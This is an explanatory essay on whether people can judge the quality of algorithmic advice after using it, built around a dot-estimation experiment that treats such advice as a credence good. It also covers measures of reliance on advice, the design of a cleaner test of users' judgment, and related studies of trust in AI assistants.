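# Can people verify the quality of algorithmic advice they have already used?

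## Search, experience and credence goods, and where algorithmic advice fits

Algorithmic advice is a recommendation or estimate that a computer system gives to a person who then makes the final decision. For example, a physician may see a suggested treatment, a judge may see a recommendation before sentencing, and a pricing manager at an online shop may see a proposed discount. Because they can ignore the advice, what they gain from it depends partly on whether they can tell how good it is. Economists have terms for this problem, which they developed to describe goods and services such as clothes, wine and car repairs.

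The terms search, experience and credence goods classify goods by when, if ever, a buyer can judge their quality. Phillip Nelson drew up the original classification in 1970, and Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods in 1973. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) illustrates the categories with everyday examples. Clothes are search goods because a buyer can learn most of what matters by inspecting them and trying them on before paying. Wine is an experience good because a buyer has to drink it to learn its quality. Petrol belongs to a separate class in Nelson's scheme, ordinary goods, whose quality everybody already knows. Credence goods are those whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. Car repairs are a standard example, since the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part on the bill.

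Whether something is a search, experience or credence good depends partly on the buyer. A mechanic who takes her own car to a garage can check the work. Dulleck and colleagues mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Physicians may differ from other people in more than their knowledge of surgery, but this is what we would expect if surgery is less of a credence good for people who understand it.

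### Two kinds of credence good

Economists apply the term "credence good" to two different situations. In the classical one, an expert seller knows what the customer needs and the customer does not. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, count doctors, lawyers, taxi drivers, mechanics and financial advisors among such sellers, and give the example of a car with a broken cooler. The mechanic can see whether a new gasket would fix it or whether the whole cooler must be replaced. The driver cannot see this beforehand. Afterwards, the driver can observe that the car works but often cannot tell whether it needed the repair it got, so the mechanic can do unnecessary work or inflate the bill.

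A label credence good has an attribute that use never reveals. The customer knows what she wants, such as organic vegetables, but cooking and eating them will not show her whether they are organic, so she has to rely on the label. Dulleck and colleagues also give the examples of tuna caught by dolphin-friendly methods and electricity from low-emission plants. *Credence attributes*, an Australian government document from Consumer Affairs Victoria, lists free-range, fair trade and country of origin among the claims that buyers struggle to check.

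Algorithms can enter a classical credence goods market on the seller's side. *Technological Shocks and Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (Erlei and Meub, 2024) studies how competing experts adopt new diagnostic technology, including algorithmic aids that complement their own judgment. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) uses experiments to study how expert services change when large language models take part in the exchange. The good in these studies is still the expert's service, but when a physician or a pricing manager consults an algorithm, the good is the advice and the physician or manager is its consumer.

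In *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) observe that policymakers and much of the academic literature implicitly treat algorithmic advice as an experience good, which a person can assess after seeing the recommendation and comparing it with their own judgment. They challenge this view with an online experiment in which people estimated the number of dots in a series of images with the help of an algorithm that guessed too low. Most participants failed to work out how good the advice was. The revised version, *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025), classifies algorithmic advice as a label credence good because its relevant attributes remain undetected after consumption.

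Algorithmic advice fits the classical category of credence goods badly. The category requires an expert who knows the quality of what he sells, and the 2022 paper leaves open whether an algorithm's developer knows this. Often the developer cannot foresee all the inputs users will enter. The value of extra quality also differs. A driver who needs a gasket gains nothing from a whole new cooler, whereas a more accurate estimate is generally worth more than a less accurate one.

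The label category is not a perfect fit either. A conventionally grown carrot may taste just like an organic one, and the buyer may never face a consequence that reveals the difference. But users can discover that advice was bad when a discount is too small and the stock does not sell, or when somebody eventually counts the dots. Accuracy is hidden only as long as the answer is, and how long that lasts varies from one use to another. It seems better to treat "algorithmic advice is a credence good" as an empirical claim about particular people, tasks and circumstances than as a fact about algorithms. Biermann and colleagues lean the same way in their revision, where they moved the credence-good analysis to an appendix and warned that such results depend heavily on the task and setting.

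Both versions of the paper conclude that people "perceive" algorithmic advice as a credence good, but the definition depends on what users can judge, regardless of what they believe they can judge. Someone who wrongly believes that she can judge the advice perceives it as an experience good, although for her it is a credence good.

### What there is to verify

"Quality" covers several quantities, and a person can be right about one and wrong about another. For example, the manager of a small shop might estimate each morning how many customers will come, and also have an algorithm that does the same. The numbers in this example are invented.

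| Day | Actual customers | Manager's estimate | Algorithm's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 140 | 80 |
| 2 | 120 | 80 | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | 130 | 70 |
| 4 | 110 | 70 | 90 |

The average error is the average size of a miss, regardless of direction. It is 20 customers for the algorithm and 40 for the manager. Bias takes direction into account, so misses in opposite directions cancel out. The algorithm is 20 too low every day, so its bias is −20 and accounts for all of its error. The manager is 40 too high on two days and 40 too low on the other two, so her bias is zero. Relative accuracy compares the advice with the user's own unaided judgment, in this case the manager's. The algorithm is twice as accurate as the manager, despite its large bias.

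The manager's best response depends on how much she knows about the bias. If she knows its direction and size, she adds 20 to each recommendation and is exactly right. If she knows only that the algorithm errs in one direction and therefore ignores it, her average error doubles, from 20 to 40. If she gets the direction wrong and subtracts 20, her average error is also 40. Biermann and colleagues make the more general point that to correct an algorithm, people have to recognise that it is biased, assess the size and direction of the bias, and judge their own performance against the algorithm's. They imagine a physician who notices that an image-recognition system behaves irregularly with respect to race and gender but cannot determine which group it disadvantages. Similarly, a pricing manager might correctly judge that a recommended price is wrong without knowing a better one.

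In the dot experiment, too, the algorithm was strongly biased but more accurate than the average unaided guess. Biermann and colleagues report the first-round figures as logarithms, which convert to roughly 1,640 dots in the image, about 600 in the algorithm's advice and about 400 in the average unaided guess. The advice was therefore too low by a factor of almost three, and the average guess by a factor of four. Many individuals still came closer than the algorithm. Whether advice is more accurate than a user's own judgment depends on both the algorithm and the user, so two colleagues who receive identical advice can both be right if one relies on it and the other disregards it.

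An algorithm's quality can also vary across the cases it handles. The dot algorithm counted samples from the edges of an image and scaled them up, which works well when the dots are evenly spread and fails when they crowd towards the centre. Biermann and colleagues give a higher-stakes example, a health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 to be biased for Black patients but not for White patients. A user who correctly judged that algorithm's average error over all patients would still have missed the racial bias, its most important flaw.

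### Judging, trusting and following

For credence goods, verification means correctly judging how accurate the advice is. Trust is a willingness to depend on the advice, with or without good grounds. Adherence is how close the person's final answer is to the algorithm's recommendation. Most of the evidence concerns adherence because researchers can observe it directly, but inferring verification from adherence requires some care.

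In the standard procedure for studying advice, a participant gives an initial estimate, sees the advice, and then gives a second estimate, which may be the same as the first. Researchers call this the judge-advisor system, where the "judge" is whoever makes the final decision. In the dot experiment, Biermann and colleagues paid participants according to the accuracy of both estimates, which gave them a reason to take the initial one seriously.

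From the three numbers one can calculate the weight on advice, the share of the distance from the initial estimate to the advice that the person moves:

weight on advice = (revised − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose that on day 1 the shop manager estimates 140, sees the algorithm's 80, and revises to 110. She has moved 30 of a possible 60, so her weight on advice is (110 − 140) / (80 − 140) = 0.5. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it fully. It is undefined when the initial estimate equals the advice, and erratic when the two are very close, because even a small revision then changes the weight a lot.

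Biermann and colleagues measure adherence differently, as the absolute difference between the logarithm of the advice and the logarithm of the guess. They took logarithms because they set no upper limit on answers and some participants typed in enormous numbers. On this scale, a distance of 0.69 means that the guess was either double the advice or half of it. The two measures can rank people's reliance on the algorithm differently. The manager who went from 140 to 110 put a weight of one half on the advice and ends up 0.32 from it. A colleague who began at 85 and kept that guess put no weight on the advice but is only 0.06 from it, so the distance measure makes him look like the closer follower.

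Neither measure is a measure of verification. If the manager in the shop example can only mix the two estimates and cannot correct the bias, the best constant weight is two thirds on the algorithm. This brings her average error down to about 13, compared with 20 for the algorithm alone and 40 for her own estimates. A manager who understood both error patterns would choose that weight, but so might one who understood neither and simply liked to rely mostly on computers.

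Biermann and colleagues argue that reliance on an algorithm comes from two beliefs, one about its performance and one about one's own capabilities. If the manager correctly estimates the algorithm's average error at 20 but wrongly thinks her own is 10, she will disregard the advice and do worse, even though she judged the algorithm correctly. If she instead believes that the algorithm is infallible, she will copy it every day and halve her error because of a false belief. So neither good nor poor results prove whether a person has verified the advice. Asking participants directly what they believe would help to separate these cases, and Biermann and colleagues name the measurement of beliefs as a task for future research.

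### What repeated use would have to achieve

People learn a wine's quality by drinking it, but they can act on a recommendation and move on to the next case without ever finding out what the right answer was. Biermann and colleagues note that some decisions occur only once, and that the consequences of others are unclear or arrive after a long delay. The shop manager is better placed because she can count her customers at closing time, but that count is information separate from the advice.

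Whether algorithmic advice is a credence good therefore depends on what else the user sees. In the simplest case, the user works through a series of cases, making an estimate for each, seeing the algorithm's advice, and then deciding, without being shown the correct answers, an explanation of the algorithm, or a rating of its accuracy. The advice is an experience good for that person in that task if their judgment of it (its average error, the direction and size of its bias, its accuracy relative to their own) becomes more accurate as the cases accumulate. It is a credence good if their judgment was wrong at the start and is no more accurate after many rounds of use.

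## The dot-guessing experiment and its main result

One of the four randomly assigned groups in the experiment by Biermann, Horton and Walter comes close to this simplest case. Participants in that group worked through 16 images with advice from the same algorithm, knew nothing about how it worked and never saw a correct answer. The claim that algorithmic advice is a credence good is based on this group's behavior.

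### The task and the algorithm

Biermann and colleagues ran the experiment online in December 2021 with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They admitted only workers who lived in the United States, had completed at least 500 jobs on the site and had an approval rate of at least 95%. Participants estimated how many dots an image contained, an estimation task in a tradition that goes back to Francis Galton's 1907 study of a contest to guess the weight of a butchered ox. The images had between 942 and 3,084 dots, too many to count in the 60 seconds allowed.

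Each of the 16 rounds had three stages. Participants first saw a new image and typed an initial estimate. They then saw the image again, together with the algorithm's estimate, and typed a revised estimate of their own. In the third stage, they saw both of their estimates and, in some arms, the correct answer. Within each round, all participants saw the same image and received the same advice.

The algorithm estimated the number of dots in an image from a biased sample. Each image measured 100 by 100 units. The algorithm counted the dots in three squares of 20 by 20 units, each covering one twenty-fifth of the image, and multiplied the average by 25. It placed the squares at random along the edges, where dots were sparse, so the estimate was always too low. In the first round, the estimate was about 600 dots, based on an average of 24 per square. The whole image had about 1,640 dots, or about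 65 for every twenty-fifth of its area.

In their revision, Biermann and colleagues describe two advantages of this task. Laypeople can do it without training, and the experimenter can make the same algorithm's advice accurate or inaccurate by rearranging the dots.

### The arms, the pay and the measures

The four arms differed in what participants saw besides the advice:

| Arm | Explanation of the algorithm | Correct answer after each round | Participants |
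|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | No | No | 324 |
| Explanation | Yes | No | 314 |
| Outcome feedback | No | Yes | 312 |
| Both | Yes | Yes | 313 |

These arms included 1,263 people in total. A fifth arm of 302 people, in which advice quality varied from round to round, appears only in later versions of the paper.

Participants received a flat fee of $0.90 and a bonus of up to 15 cents for each of their 32 estimates, for a maximum bonus of $4.80. Each dot of error reduced the bonus by 0.02 cents, so an estimate that missed by 750 dots or more earned nothing. Biermann and colleagues chose this wide range because they feared that some people would be disheartened when they first saw so many dots and might stop trying if only a near-perfect answer paid. Participants took a little over 14 minutes and earned $2.33 on average, including $1.43 in bonuses.

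Participants could not use the bonus as feedback during the task. In the no-aid arm, the screen at the end of each round showed only the participant's own two estimates, and people learned their total earnings only after they had finished. The bonus could not fall below zero, so an estimate of ten million earned the same bonus as one that missed by 750, and careless or absurd answers carried no extra penalty.

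About 6% of the revised estimates across the four arms were below 100, although no image had fewer than 942 dots, and a number of people entered zero. At the other end, one person in the no-aid arm gave revised estimates that typically differed from the advice by a factor of more than 13,000. The researchers took logarithms, which reduces the influence of these numbers but does not remove it.

Besides adherence, the researchers measured performance, defined as the log distance between an estimate and the true number of dots. For both measures, a smaller number means a closer estimate. To compare arms, they averaged each person's 16 distances, because estimates by the same person are not independent.

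### The first round

The first round was the only one in which participants made an initial estimate before seeing any advice. In that round, the image had about 1,640 dots, the advice was about 600, and the average initial estimate was about 400. Biermann and colleagues report these figures as logarithms of 7.4, 6.4 and 6.0.

Only estimates between roughly 890 and 2,390 dots earned a bonus on this image. The advice was off by about 1,040 dots, so anyone who copied it earned no bonus. Rounding in the published logarithms doesn't change this result, since even with the most favourable values the advice was off by more than 900 dots. The average unaided estimate of 400 also earned no bonus. A participant who moved from 400 to 600 came closer to the truth but still earned no bonus.

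For other starting points, the same advice could lower or raise a participant's earnings. Suppose one participant first estimates 1,200 dots, which is 440 too low and earns about 6 cents. If she moves halfway to the advice, her estimate falls to 900 and earns a fraction of a cent. Another participant first estimates 3,000, which earns nothing. If he moves halfway, his estimate falls to 1,800, which is within about 160 dots of the truth and earns about 12 cents. Both give the advice a weight of one half, but he gains because his first estimate was too high and the low advice brings him closer to the truth.

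How often copying the advice earned a bonus in other rounds depends on how many dots the images had. If the advice underestimated the count by the same proportion each time, copying it would have earned a bonus only on images with fewer than about 1,190 dots, which is near the bottom of the range.

### How people used the advice without any aid

In the no-aid arm, the average revised estimate was closer to the advice than the average initial estimate was in all 16 rounds. Biermann and colleagues report the following mean log distances between the estimates and the advice for the 324 participants.

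| Round | Initial estimate | Revised estimate | Round | Initial estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29 | 0.59 | 9 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.88 | 10 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 11 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 12 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 13 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 14 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 15 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 16 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

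In round 1, the distance between estimates and advice fell from 1.29 to 0.59 after revision. The typical initial estimate differed from the advice by a factor of about 3.6, and the typical revised estimate by a factor of 1.8. For comparison, the correct answer in that round was 1.0 away from the advice. In round 16, the distance fell from 0.68 to 0.49, or from a factor of 2.0 to 1.6. The difference between initial and revised estimates was statistically significant in every round except the fourth.

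The revised estimates did not drift away from the advice over the session, as they should have if people had gradually noticed the bias and corrected for it. Their mean distance from the advice was about 0.59 over the first four rounds, 0.36 over the next eight and 0.40 over the last four. Each round also brought a new image, so changes between rounds don't measure learning alone, but there is no sign of a large correction. Over the whole session, the revised estimates were on average 0.43 from the advice and 0.90 from the truth, or about twice as far from the truth on the log scale. A distance of 0.90 corresponds to being wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

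The initial estimates changed more. Their mean distance to the advice fell from about 0.95 in the first four rounds to 0.59 in the last four, even though participants made them before seeing that round's advice. Biermann and colleagues suggest that people used the last recommendation as a reference point for their next estimate. In the second round, the initial estimates clustered around the number the algorithm had recommended in the first. So participants probably did learn from repeated use what sort of number the algorithm would produce, which made their own estimates less useful as a check on it.

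People converged on the advice less consistently than the averages suggest. In the researchers' plots, the revised estimates peak at the recommendation, but the plots leave out estimates below about 150 and above about 3,000. When all answers are included, the revised estimates were less spread out than the initial ones in only 10 of the 16 rounds, because a few people's answers stayed very far from the recommendation. Many participants followed the algorithm closely, while others ignored it or entered something strange, and the average distance combines them all.

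In an appendix to the revised paper, Biermann and colleagues count how many people copied the advice exactly and how many kept their initial estimate. They describe a "consistent reduction in trust in algorithmic advice across all treatments", which include the no-aid arm. They seem to mean that trust fell over the rounds. If so, some people did become warier of the algorithm as they used it, but this did not move the average revised estimate towards the truth.

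### From adherence to a credence good

Biermann and colleagues argue that if algorithmic advice were an experience good, participants would learn to make the best use of it. In every round, participants could compare the advice with their own estimate, which the researchers had them write down first. Over repeated rounds, they could notice that the algorithm was too low and eventually move away from its recommendations and towards the truth. Because the revised estimates never shifted in this way, the researchers concluded that people could not assess the algorithm's quality even after using it repeatedly. Their first stated result is that people perceive algorithmic advice as a credence good.

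They put particular weight on participants whose initial estimate lay between the advice and the truth, like the woman who began with 1,200. Such a person is already closer to the truth than the algorithm is, so any move towards the advice takes her further away and can only reduce her bonus. Yet this group, too, moved towards the advice in all rounds. Looking at this group avoids a problem with the averages, which is that moving somewhat towards the advice was often a good idea. In the no-aid arm, the advice was more accurate than the average initial estimate in 14 of the 16 rounds.

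The 2022 paper does not report how many people were in this position or how far they moved, so we cannot tell how much of the overall result comes from them. Identifying them also requires knowing the correct answer. The woman whose estimate is 1,200 sees a recommendation of 600, but nothing on her screen shows whether her number is too high or the recommendation is too low.

In optional comments at the end, one participant wrote that the algorithm "consistently underestimated the number of dots", and another distrusted it because its numbers seemed too low. Both were right about the direction of the bias. A third thought "that it was overestimating". A fourth wrote that they quickly came to depend on the algorithm and came close to guessing what it would predict.

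Participants who compared the advice with their own estimates could reach opposite conclusions. In the first round, the advice of 600 would seem too high to someone who had estimated 400 and too low to someone who had estimated 1,200. Because the average initial estimate was around 400, the comparison that was supposed to reveal the algorithm's flaws would have led many people to conclude wrongly that its advice was too high.

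Biermann and colleagues acknowledge that some participants recognised the bias. They treat the nature of the good as an empirical question about how the majority assess the algorithm, and they conclude from the estimates that most people followed the advice closely and never realised that they could earn more by moving away from it. They quote comments as illustrations but do not report how many of the 324 participants thought that the algorithm was too low, too high or about right. The estimates establish that most people did not correct the algorithm. The further claim that they could not judge it is an interpretation, though a plausible one given how little information they had.

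### How the claim changed

In December 2022 the claim was the paper's title and its first finding. The abstract stated that people cannot verify the algorithm's quality in this setting. Even then, the authors did not extend the claim to all algorithms. They thought it would apply where neither the person nor the algorithm is obviously better, and warned that people might react differently to a more subjective task than counting dots.

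By February 2024, the study's emphasis had shifted from credence goods to the kinds of information that help people assess advice. Biermann (2024) included the study in his University of Hamburg doctoral dissertation, *Of Discussions, Beliefs, and Algorithms*, as a chapter with the new title *Advised by an Algorithm*. The chapter added the arm with varying advice quality, which brought the sample to 1,565, and its abstract no longer mentioned credence goods. A 2024 conference version by Biermann and colleagues has a similar title, and its reference list still includes several works on credence goods.

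The dissertation is cautious about interpreting absolute levels of adherence and performance, because these depend strongly on the task and context, and it concentrates on differences between arms. For example, people might follow the advice less when they see the correct answers. Because the arms share the same images, pay and algorithm, comparing them isolates the effect of the answers. The caution applies directly to the original credence-good claim, which relies not on such a comparison but on how closely people followed the advice in a single arm. This might have been quite different with easier images, a worse algorithm or participants who had more confidence in their own estimates.

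The version of 14 February 2025 puts the credence-good analysis in an appendix. Its main text says only that one "might therefore consider algorithmic advice to be a credence good", and again points to the task and setting. The round-by-round figures are the same as in 2022, but the conclusion drawn from them is more cautious. This appears to be the latest version, and as of October 2026 no journal seems to have published the paper.

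The appendix keeps the wording of the original result but adds two reservations. One is that participants may have assumed the algorithm was better than people, since otherwise nobody would use it. Biermann and colleagues allow that this assumption may be justified. A person who holds it can see a large gap between her estimate and the advice in every round and reasonably blame her own estimate each time. Her closeness to the algorithm would then reflect what she believed before the first image as much as what she failed to learn afterwards.

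The other, more basic reservation is that people may generally be unable to learn without feedback or an explanation, in which case the no-aid arm was bound to produce the result it did. The authors reply in a footnote that learning was possible because participants did the task repeatedly and gave an estimate both before and after seeing the advice. Whether this is enough depends on what a person can infer from repeated disagreements with an algorithm when she never finds out whether she or the algorithm was right.

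## What a clean test of users' judgment requires

Biermann and colleagues inferred that participants in the no-aid arm could not judge the algorithm's quality, because they kept following it even though its estimates were too low. That inference holds only if people who could judge the algorithm would have acted differently, and in this experiment some of them would have acted much the same.

### When following biased advice makes sense

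Following the advice helped on average, since the advice was more accurate than the average initial estimate in 14 of the 16 rounds. In the first round, the advice was 1.0 below the truth on the log scale and the average initial estimate was 1.4 below. A participant who started at that average and gave the advice a weight of w (on the log scale) ended up 1.4 − 0.4w below the truth, so giving the advice more weight made her more accurate. If she had correctly worked out that the algorithm was better than she was, but not that its estimates were too low, her best response would have been to copy it.

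The participants whose initial estimate lay between the advice and the truth are better evidence for the researchers' view, because moving towards the advice could only hurt them. But they could not know they were in this group, and even a person who uses good advice perfectly will often be in it. Suppose a person and an algorithm both make unbiased estimates with independent, normally distributed errors, with standard deviations of 20 for the person and 10 for the algorithm. The person's best policy is to give the advice a weight of 0.8. Her initial estimate will still lie between the advice and the truth in arctan(10/20)/π, or about 15%, of cases. In all of these, her best policy takes her further from the truth, so anyone who looked only at them would think she was using the advice badly.

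Unlike the algorithm in this example, the dot algorithm always erred in the same direction. Biermann and colleagues think participants could have noticed this over repeated rounds. But a participant whose estimates were always higher than the advice could explain the difference equally well by her own tendency to guess too high.

### What adherence leaves open

Three participants could each estimate 900 dots, see advice of 600, and revise to 700 for different reasons. The first thinks the algorithm is excellent. The second thinks it is mediocre but that her own guesses are worse. The third has no opinion of the algorithm, but seeing 600 pulls her next guess towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. All three give the advice a weight of two thirds, but only the first has badly misjudged the algorithm.

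Biermann and colleagues consider all three explanations plausible and suspect that people who know nothing about an algorithm are too optimistic about it. They cannot distinguish between the explanations because they recorded participants' estimates but not their beliefs.

Recording what people believe about each answer would not be enough either. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (DGP stands for "data-generating process", here whatever produces the recommendations), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed photographs of faces to 377 people in the United States. In each of 160 rounds, participants stated the probability that the person in the photograph was over 21, saw an AI recommendation of "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and stated the probability again. The researchers paid them for accuracy.

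To find out how accurate people think an algorithm is, it seems better to ask them than to infer it from how much they change their probability estimates. Suppose a participant believes that the AI is right 70% of the time, whatever the person's true age. By Bayes' rule, a recommendation of "over 21" should raise her probability that the person is over 21 by 20 points if she was undecided (from 50% to 70%), but by only 6 points if she was nearly sure the person was not (from 5% to 11%). Participants instead moved further when the recommendation contradicted something they were nearly sure of than when they were undecided. A researcher who worked backwards from these changes would conclude that the same participant thought highly of the AI in one round and poorly of it in another.

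Even this would not have been enough in the no-aid arm, where everybody received advice from the same poor algorithm. If participants had rated it highly, they might have been unable to tell good advice from bad, or they might have rated a better algorithm higher still. The fifth arm varied the quality of the advice by alternating between images with dots crowded towards the centre and images with evenly spread dots. Biermann and colleagues found that participants followed the accurate advice more closely. However, these participants had both the explanation and the correct answers, so their behaviour is little evidence of what people can judge without such help.

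The initial estimates are also a problem, because only those in the first round were free of the algorithm's influence. In later rounds, participants who started from the last recommendation would see the algorithm's recommendations get closer and closer to their own estimates, and could take this as confirmation that the algorithm was right.

This problem weakens both the first objection and the original inference, because the figure of 14 out of 16 rounds relies mostly on initial estimates that earlier advice had influenced. Participants in the outcome-feedback arm saw the same images and advice, but their average initial estimate beat the advice in 14 of the 16 rounds. So whether the algorithm was better than its users depended on what the users had already seen.

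### A cleaner experiment

The dot task would still be a good basis for a cleaner test because the researcher knows every correct answer and can repeat the task many times. Participants should first estimate the number of dots in every image without any advice. This measures each person's accuracy before the algorithm can influence it.

The researcher then randomly assigns participants to algorithms of different quality. One group might receive advice that is off by 10% on average, another by 30% and a third by 60%, with some algorithms guessing too low and others too high. The test needs at least two levels of quality, and a third helps show whether people notice moderate differences or only very bad advice. All groups should see the same images. In the fifth arm of the original experiment, the images changed along with the quality of the advice, and people may find evenly spread dots easier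 to estimate.

Participants then use the algorithm for many rounds without seeing a correct answer. Before the first round, and at intervals afterwards, the researcher asks them how large the algorithm's average error is, whether it tends to guess too high or too low and by how much, and how large their own average error is. Participants earn more the closer these answers are to the true figures, but they learn their earnings only at the end, since learning them earlier would reveal something about the algorithm. Repeated questions might make people think about accuracy more than they normally would. The researcher can check for this by asking some participants only once, after the last round.

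Further groups should use the same algorithms and see the correct answer after each round, to show whether participants can judge the algorithms at all when they have the necessary information. Another group should see correct answers but receive no advice, as Biermann and colleagues suggest. People who see a correct answer learn how accurate the algorithm and their own estimate were, and they can use that answer as a starting point in the next round. If people who get correct answers without advice estimate just as well as people who get both, the improvement probably has little to do with judging the algorithm.

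To show that algorithmic advice in particular is a credence good, a study also needs a group that receives the same numbers from a human adviser. People might be just as bad at judging another person's advice, in which case the problem is with advice in general.

### Comparing judged quality with true quality

One simple statistic for such an experiment, proposed here rather than taken from the literature, is the slope from a regression of judged quality on true quality:

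judged error = a + b × true error

The judged error is the average error that a participant attributes to the algorithm she was given, and the true error is that algorithm's actual average error. The researcher estimates the equation separately for each point in the session. Before anyone has used the advice, the slope b should be close to 0, since participants don't yet know anything about the algorithm they will get. With use, b should rise towards 1 if the advice is an experience good, but stay near 0 if it is a credence good, however long participants use it.

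Suppose one group of shop managers gets forecasts that are off by 10 customers on average, and another gets forecasts that are off by 40. The slope is the difference between the two groups' average judgments divided by the true difference in error, which is 30. The invented numbers below show what the two kinds of good judgment might look like.

| | Judged error of the good algorithm (true error 10) | Judged error of the poor algorithm (true error 40) | Slope |
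|---|---|---|---|
| Experience good, before use | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Experience good, after 8 rounds | 17 | 29 | 0.40 |
| Experience good, after 16 rounds | 13 | 37 | 0.80 |
| Credence good, before use | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Credence good, after 8 rounds | 17 | 19 | 0.07 |
| Credence good, after 16 rounds | 15 | 16 | 0.03 |

In the credence-good case, managers come to think better of the algorithm as they get used to it, whether it is good or poor. A researcher who studied only the good algorithm would see their judgments move from 20 to 15, halfway to the true value, and might conclude that they were learning. A researcher who studied only the poor algorithm would see judgments move further from the truth and might conclude that use misleads people. A researcher who studied both would see that the judgments hardly depend on the algorithm's quality.

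The researcher should report the average gap between judged and true error as well as the slope, because a slope of 1 does not guarantee accurate judgments. If every manager underestimated the error by 8 customers, the slope would be 1 but every judgment would be wrong.

A slope near 0 can also be hard to interpret. If individual judgments have a standard deviation of 15 customers, the 95% confidence interval around the slope is about ±0.14 for groups of 100 people. For groups of 20 it is about ±0.31, so a slope near 0 could still be consistent with substantial learning. Careless participants also lower the slope. If a fifth of participants type arbitrary numbers and the rest judge perfectly, the slope is about 0.8. If the slope rises in the groups that see correct answers but not in the groups that don't, carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the low slope.

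The same regression works for bias if the researcher uses signed errors, for example with algorithms whose guesses are, on average, 20 too low, 20 too high, or correct. People may well do better on one measure than the other. A manager could sense that her forecasts are poor without knowing whether to adjust them up or down.

### How close recent experiments come

The closest existing test varies the quality of advice both with and without feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts before they received any advice. They then discussed five of these questions with a large language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer always, half of the time, or never, depending on the participant's randomly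 assigned group. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure the model's influence.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the consistently helpful model persuaded them 67% of the time and the consistently unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. If we assume a linear relationship, each additional percentage point of true accuracy raised persuasion by 0.46 points with feedback and lowered it by 0.10 points without it. Jones and colleagues describe the two models as equally persuasive when there was no feedback. They also found that participants generally relied heavily on the models from the start, and relied on them less only when they saw evidence of errors. This fits the idea that people expect an algorithm to work before they have tried it.

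This is stronger evidence than the no-aid arm of the dot experiment because the advisers ranged from always right to always wrong, and the results with feedback show that participants could respond to the difference. But it is still evidence about reliance, which can differ from participants' opinion of the model. A participant might think little of a model and still find one of its arguments convincing. And on a two-choice question, someone who realised that the model was always wrong could always be right by picking the other answer, so they would never follow its advice. Another of the experiments addresses the concern about convincing arguments by giving some participants only the supposedly correct answer, with no argument for it. There, too, the adviser's record mattered only when participants received feedback.

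The table compares the parts of the three studies in which participants had the least information.

| | Dot experiment, no-aid arm | Jones and colleagues, no feedback | Kovach and colleagues, no information about the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of advice | 16 | 5 | 160 |
| Levels of advice quality | 1 | 2 or 3 | 1 |
| All unaided answers collected before any advice | No | Yes | No |
| Beliefs about the adviser | Optional comments | Ratings in a final survey | Beliefs about the AI's accuracy |
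| Human adviser for comparison | No | No | No |

In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared language models with human advisers. Participants relied on the models 83% of the time and on people 65%, but they all received feedback, so we don't know whether people without feedback would have judged human advisers any better. Earlier experiments that Jones and colleagues cite give some reason to think they might, at least in easy cases. In those experiments, people adapted to the quality of human advisers without feedback, for instance when the adviser was much less accurate than they were.

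### Benchmarks for the use of advice

A test of judgment shows whether people know how good the advice is. To measure how much their mistakes worsen their decisions, we also need a benchmark for the best possible use of the advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide one in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* for decisions in which a person chooses between her own answer and the algorithm's. They define reliance as the probability that she chooses the algorithm's answer when the two differ.

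Suppose a person and an algorithm disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one is right each time. The algorithm is right in 90% of the 50 clear cases but only 30% of the 50 murky ones. Someone who always follows the algorithm gets 45 + 15 = 60 answers right, compared with 40 for someone who always follows her own judgment. The better of these two scores, 60, is the rational baseline. Someone who follows the algorithm in the clear cases and herself in the murky ones gets 45 + 35 = 80 right, which is the rational benchmark. Choosing case by case can therefore add at most 20 correct answers over the baseline.

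A user who follows the algorithm in 40 of the clear cases and 30 of the murky ones would get 60 answers right on average, no more than if she had copied it every time. Guo and colleagues split her loss of 20 into reliance loss, which comes from following the algorithm too often, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Even with perfect knowledge of the cases, a person who followed the algorithm 70 times would get at most 72 right, so 8 of the 20 lost answers are reliance loss. The other 12 are discrimination loss.

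They applied this method to three earlier experiments. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with the help of an AI. They followed its advice more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In a study by Lai and Tan, participants tried to detect fake hotel reviews, and the AI was so much better at this than they were that even a perfectly rational user would have gained little by consulting her own judgment. A test of how people use advice therefore needs a task in which they know something that the algorithm doesn't.

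In the third study, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Reliance loss was lower when participants made their own prediction before they saw the AI's, although discrimination loss was slightly higher. So the initial estimate in the standard procedure, which measures what people think, may also change how they use the advice.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge two limits that matter for credence goods. Their framework does not cover tasks like dot guessing, in which people can choose any number, not just their own estimate or the advice. It also cannot distinguish discrimination loss caused by misjudging the algorithm from loss caused by misjudging oneself.

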